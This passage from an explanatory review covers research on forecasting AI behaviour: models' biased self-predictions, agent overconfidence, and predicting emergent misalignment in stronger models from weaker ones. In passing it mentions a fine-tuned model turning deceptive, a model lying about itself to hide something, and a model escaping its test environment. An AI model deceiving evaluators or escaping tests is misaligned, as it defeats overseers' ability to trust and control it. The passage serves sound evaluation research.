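| Its own forecast after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its forecast for AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

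Asking a model to predict its own behaviour was the least accurate method. On tests of harmful behaviour, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a typical AI agent. The strongest models were not clearly better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general idea of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them, and apply it to themselves with a favourable bias. This seems to be almost the reverse of how people predict others, since people start from what they know about themselves.

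Models are also too optimistic about whether they will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found agents that predicted a 77% success rate but achieved 22%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found overconfidence in every model tested, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. An evaluator who relied on these estimates would overestimate the models but overlook few of their abilities. None of this research involved a model that was trying to hide something, and such a model could lie.

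### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

In Blandfort and Pawar's comparison, the best predictor of a model's behaviour was the behaviour of other models. This method doesn't require anyone to understand the model in question, much as an insurer can set a new driver's premium from the accident records of similar drivers. It works because models behave alike in many ways. It fails where they differ, as on one test of whether agents keep to a policy, where the correlation was −0.09.

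This method also depends on having suitable models to compare with. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that researchers can predict a model's missing test scores more accurately when their data includes a model with similar results and models released around the same time. A system that differs sharply from all earlier ones is therefore the hardest to predict this way, but evaluators would most like to be warned about such a system.

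Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested directly whether results from weaker models help predict stronger ones. They studied a known problem where further training on examples with a narrow flaw makes a model misbehave more widely. For example, a model trained on flattering business advice might also become deceptive. They trained a forecaster on results from 12 models to predict, before this further training, whether a particular kind of misbehaviour would increase. They then tested it on five stronger models, with training data it had not seen.

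Leading AI models did badly when the researchers simply asked them for a forecast, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.65. When the five models forecast their own behaviour, the figure was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers then divided the problem into four smaller measurements:

- how often this kind of misbehaviour had increased in the weaker models
- how strongly the training data pushed towards it, as judged by an AI model that had read the data
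- how strongly the data pushed towards misbehaviour of any kind
- how often the model already misbehaved in this way

A simple statistical formula that combined these measurements reached 0.80. It was right about 70% of the time on a set of cases in which half the increases happened. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four numbers, its probabilities were less realistic, but it ranked the cases almost as well (0.79), so the advantage came mostly from the choice of measurements.

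That is a good result for a forecast about stronger models, but the increase in strength was small. The five models included GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, both far behind the best systems of late 2026. The researchers also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not show what a model does when it is free to act. If a new model is the first able to break out of its test environment, the records of weaker models contain no successful escapes.

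The imitation argument applies to a weaker AI model forecasting a stronger one as much as it does to people. The weaker model can still forecast how often the stronger one will misbehave, or notice that its behaviour has changed. The argument doesn't apply to a stronger forecaster, but developers testing their best model may not have one, and a forecaster trained similarly to the model being tested may overlook the same things.

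Chen and colleagues asked their forecaster about 16 kinds of misbehaviour that people had already named. To find out whether it could also predict kinds that nobody had named, they suggest leaving some kinds out of its training and checking whether it still flags the data that causes them. They have not yet run that experiment.
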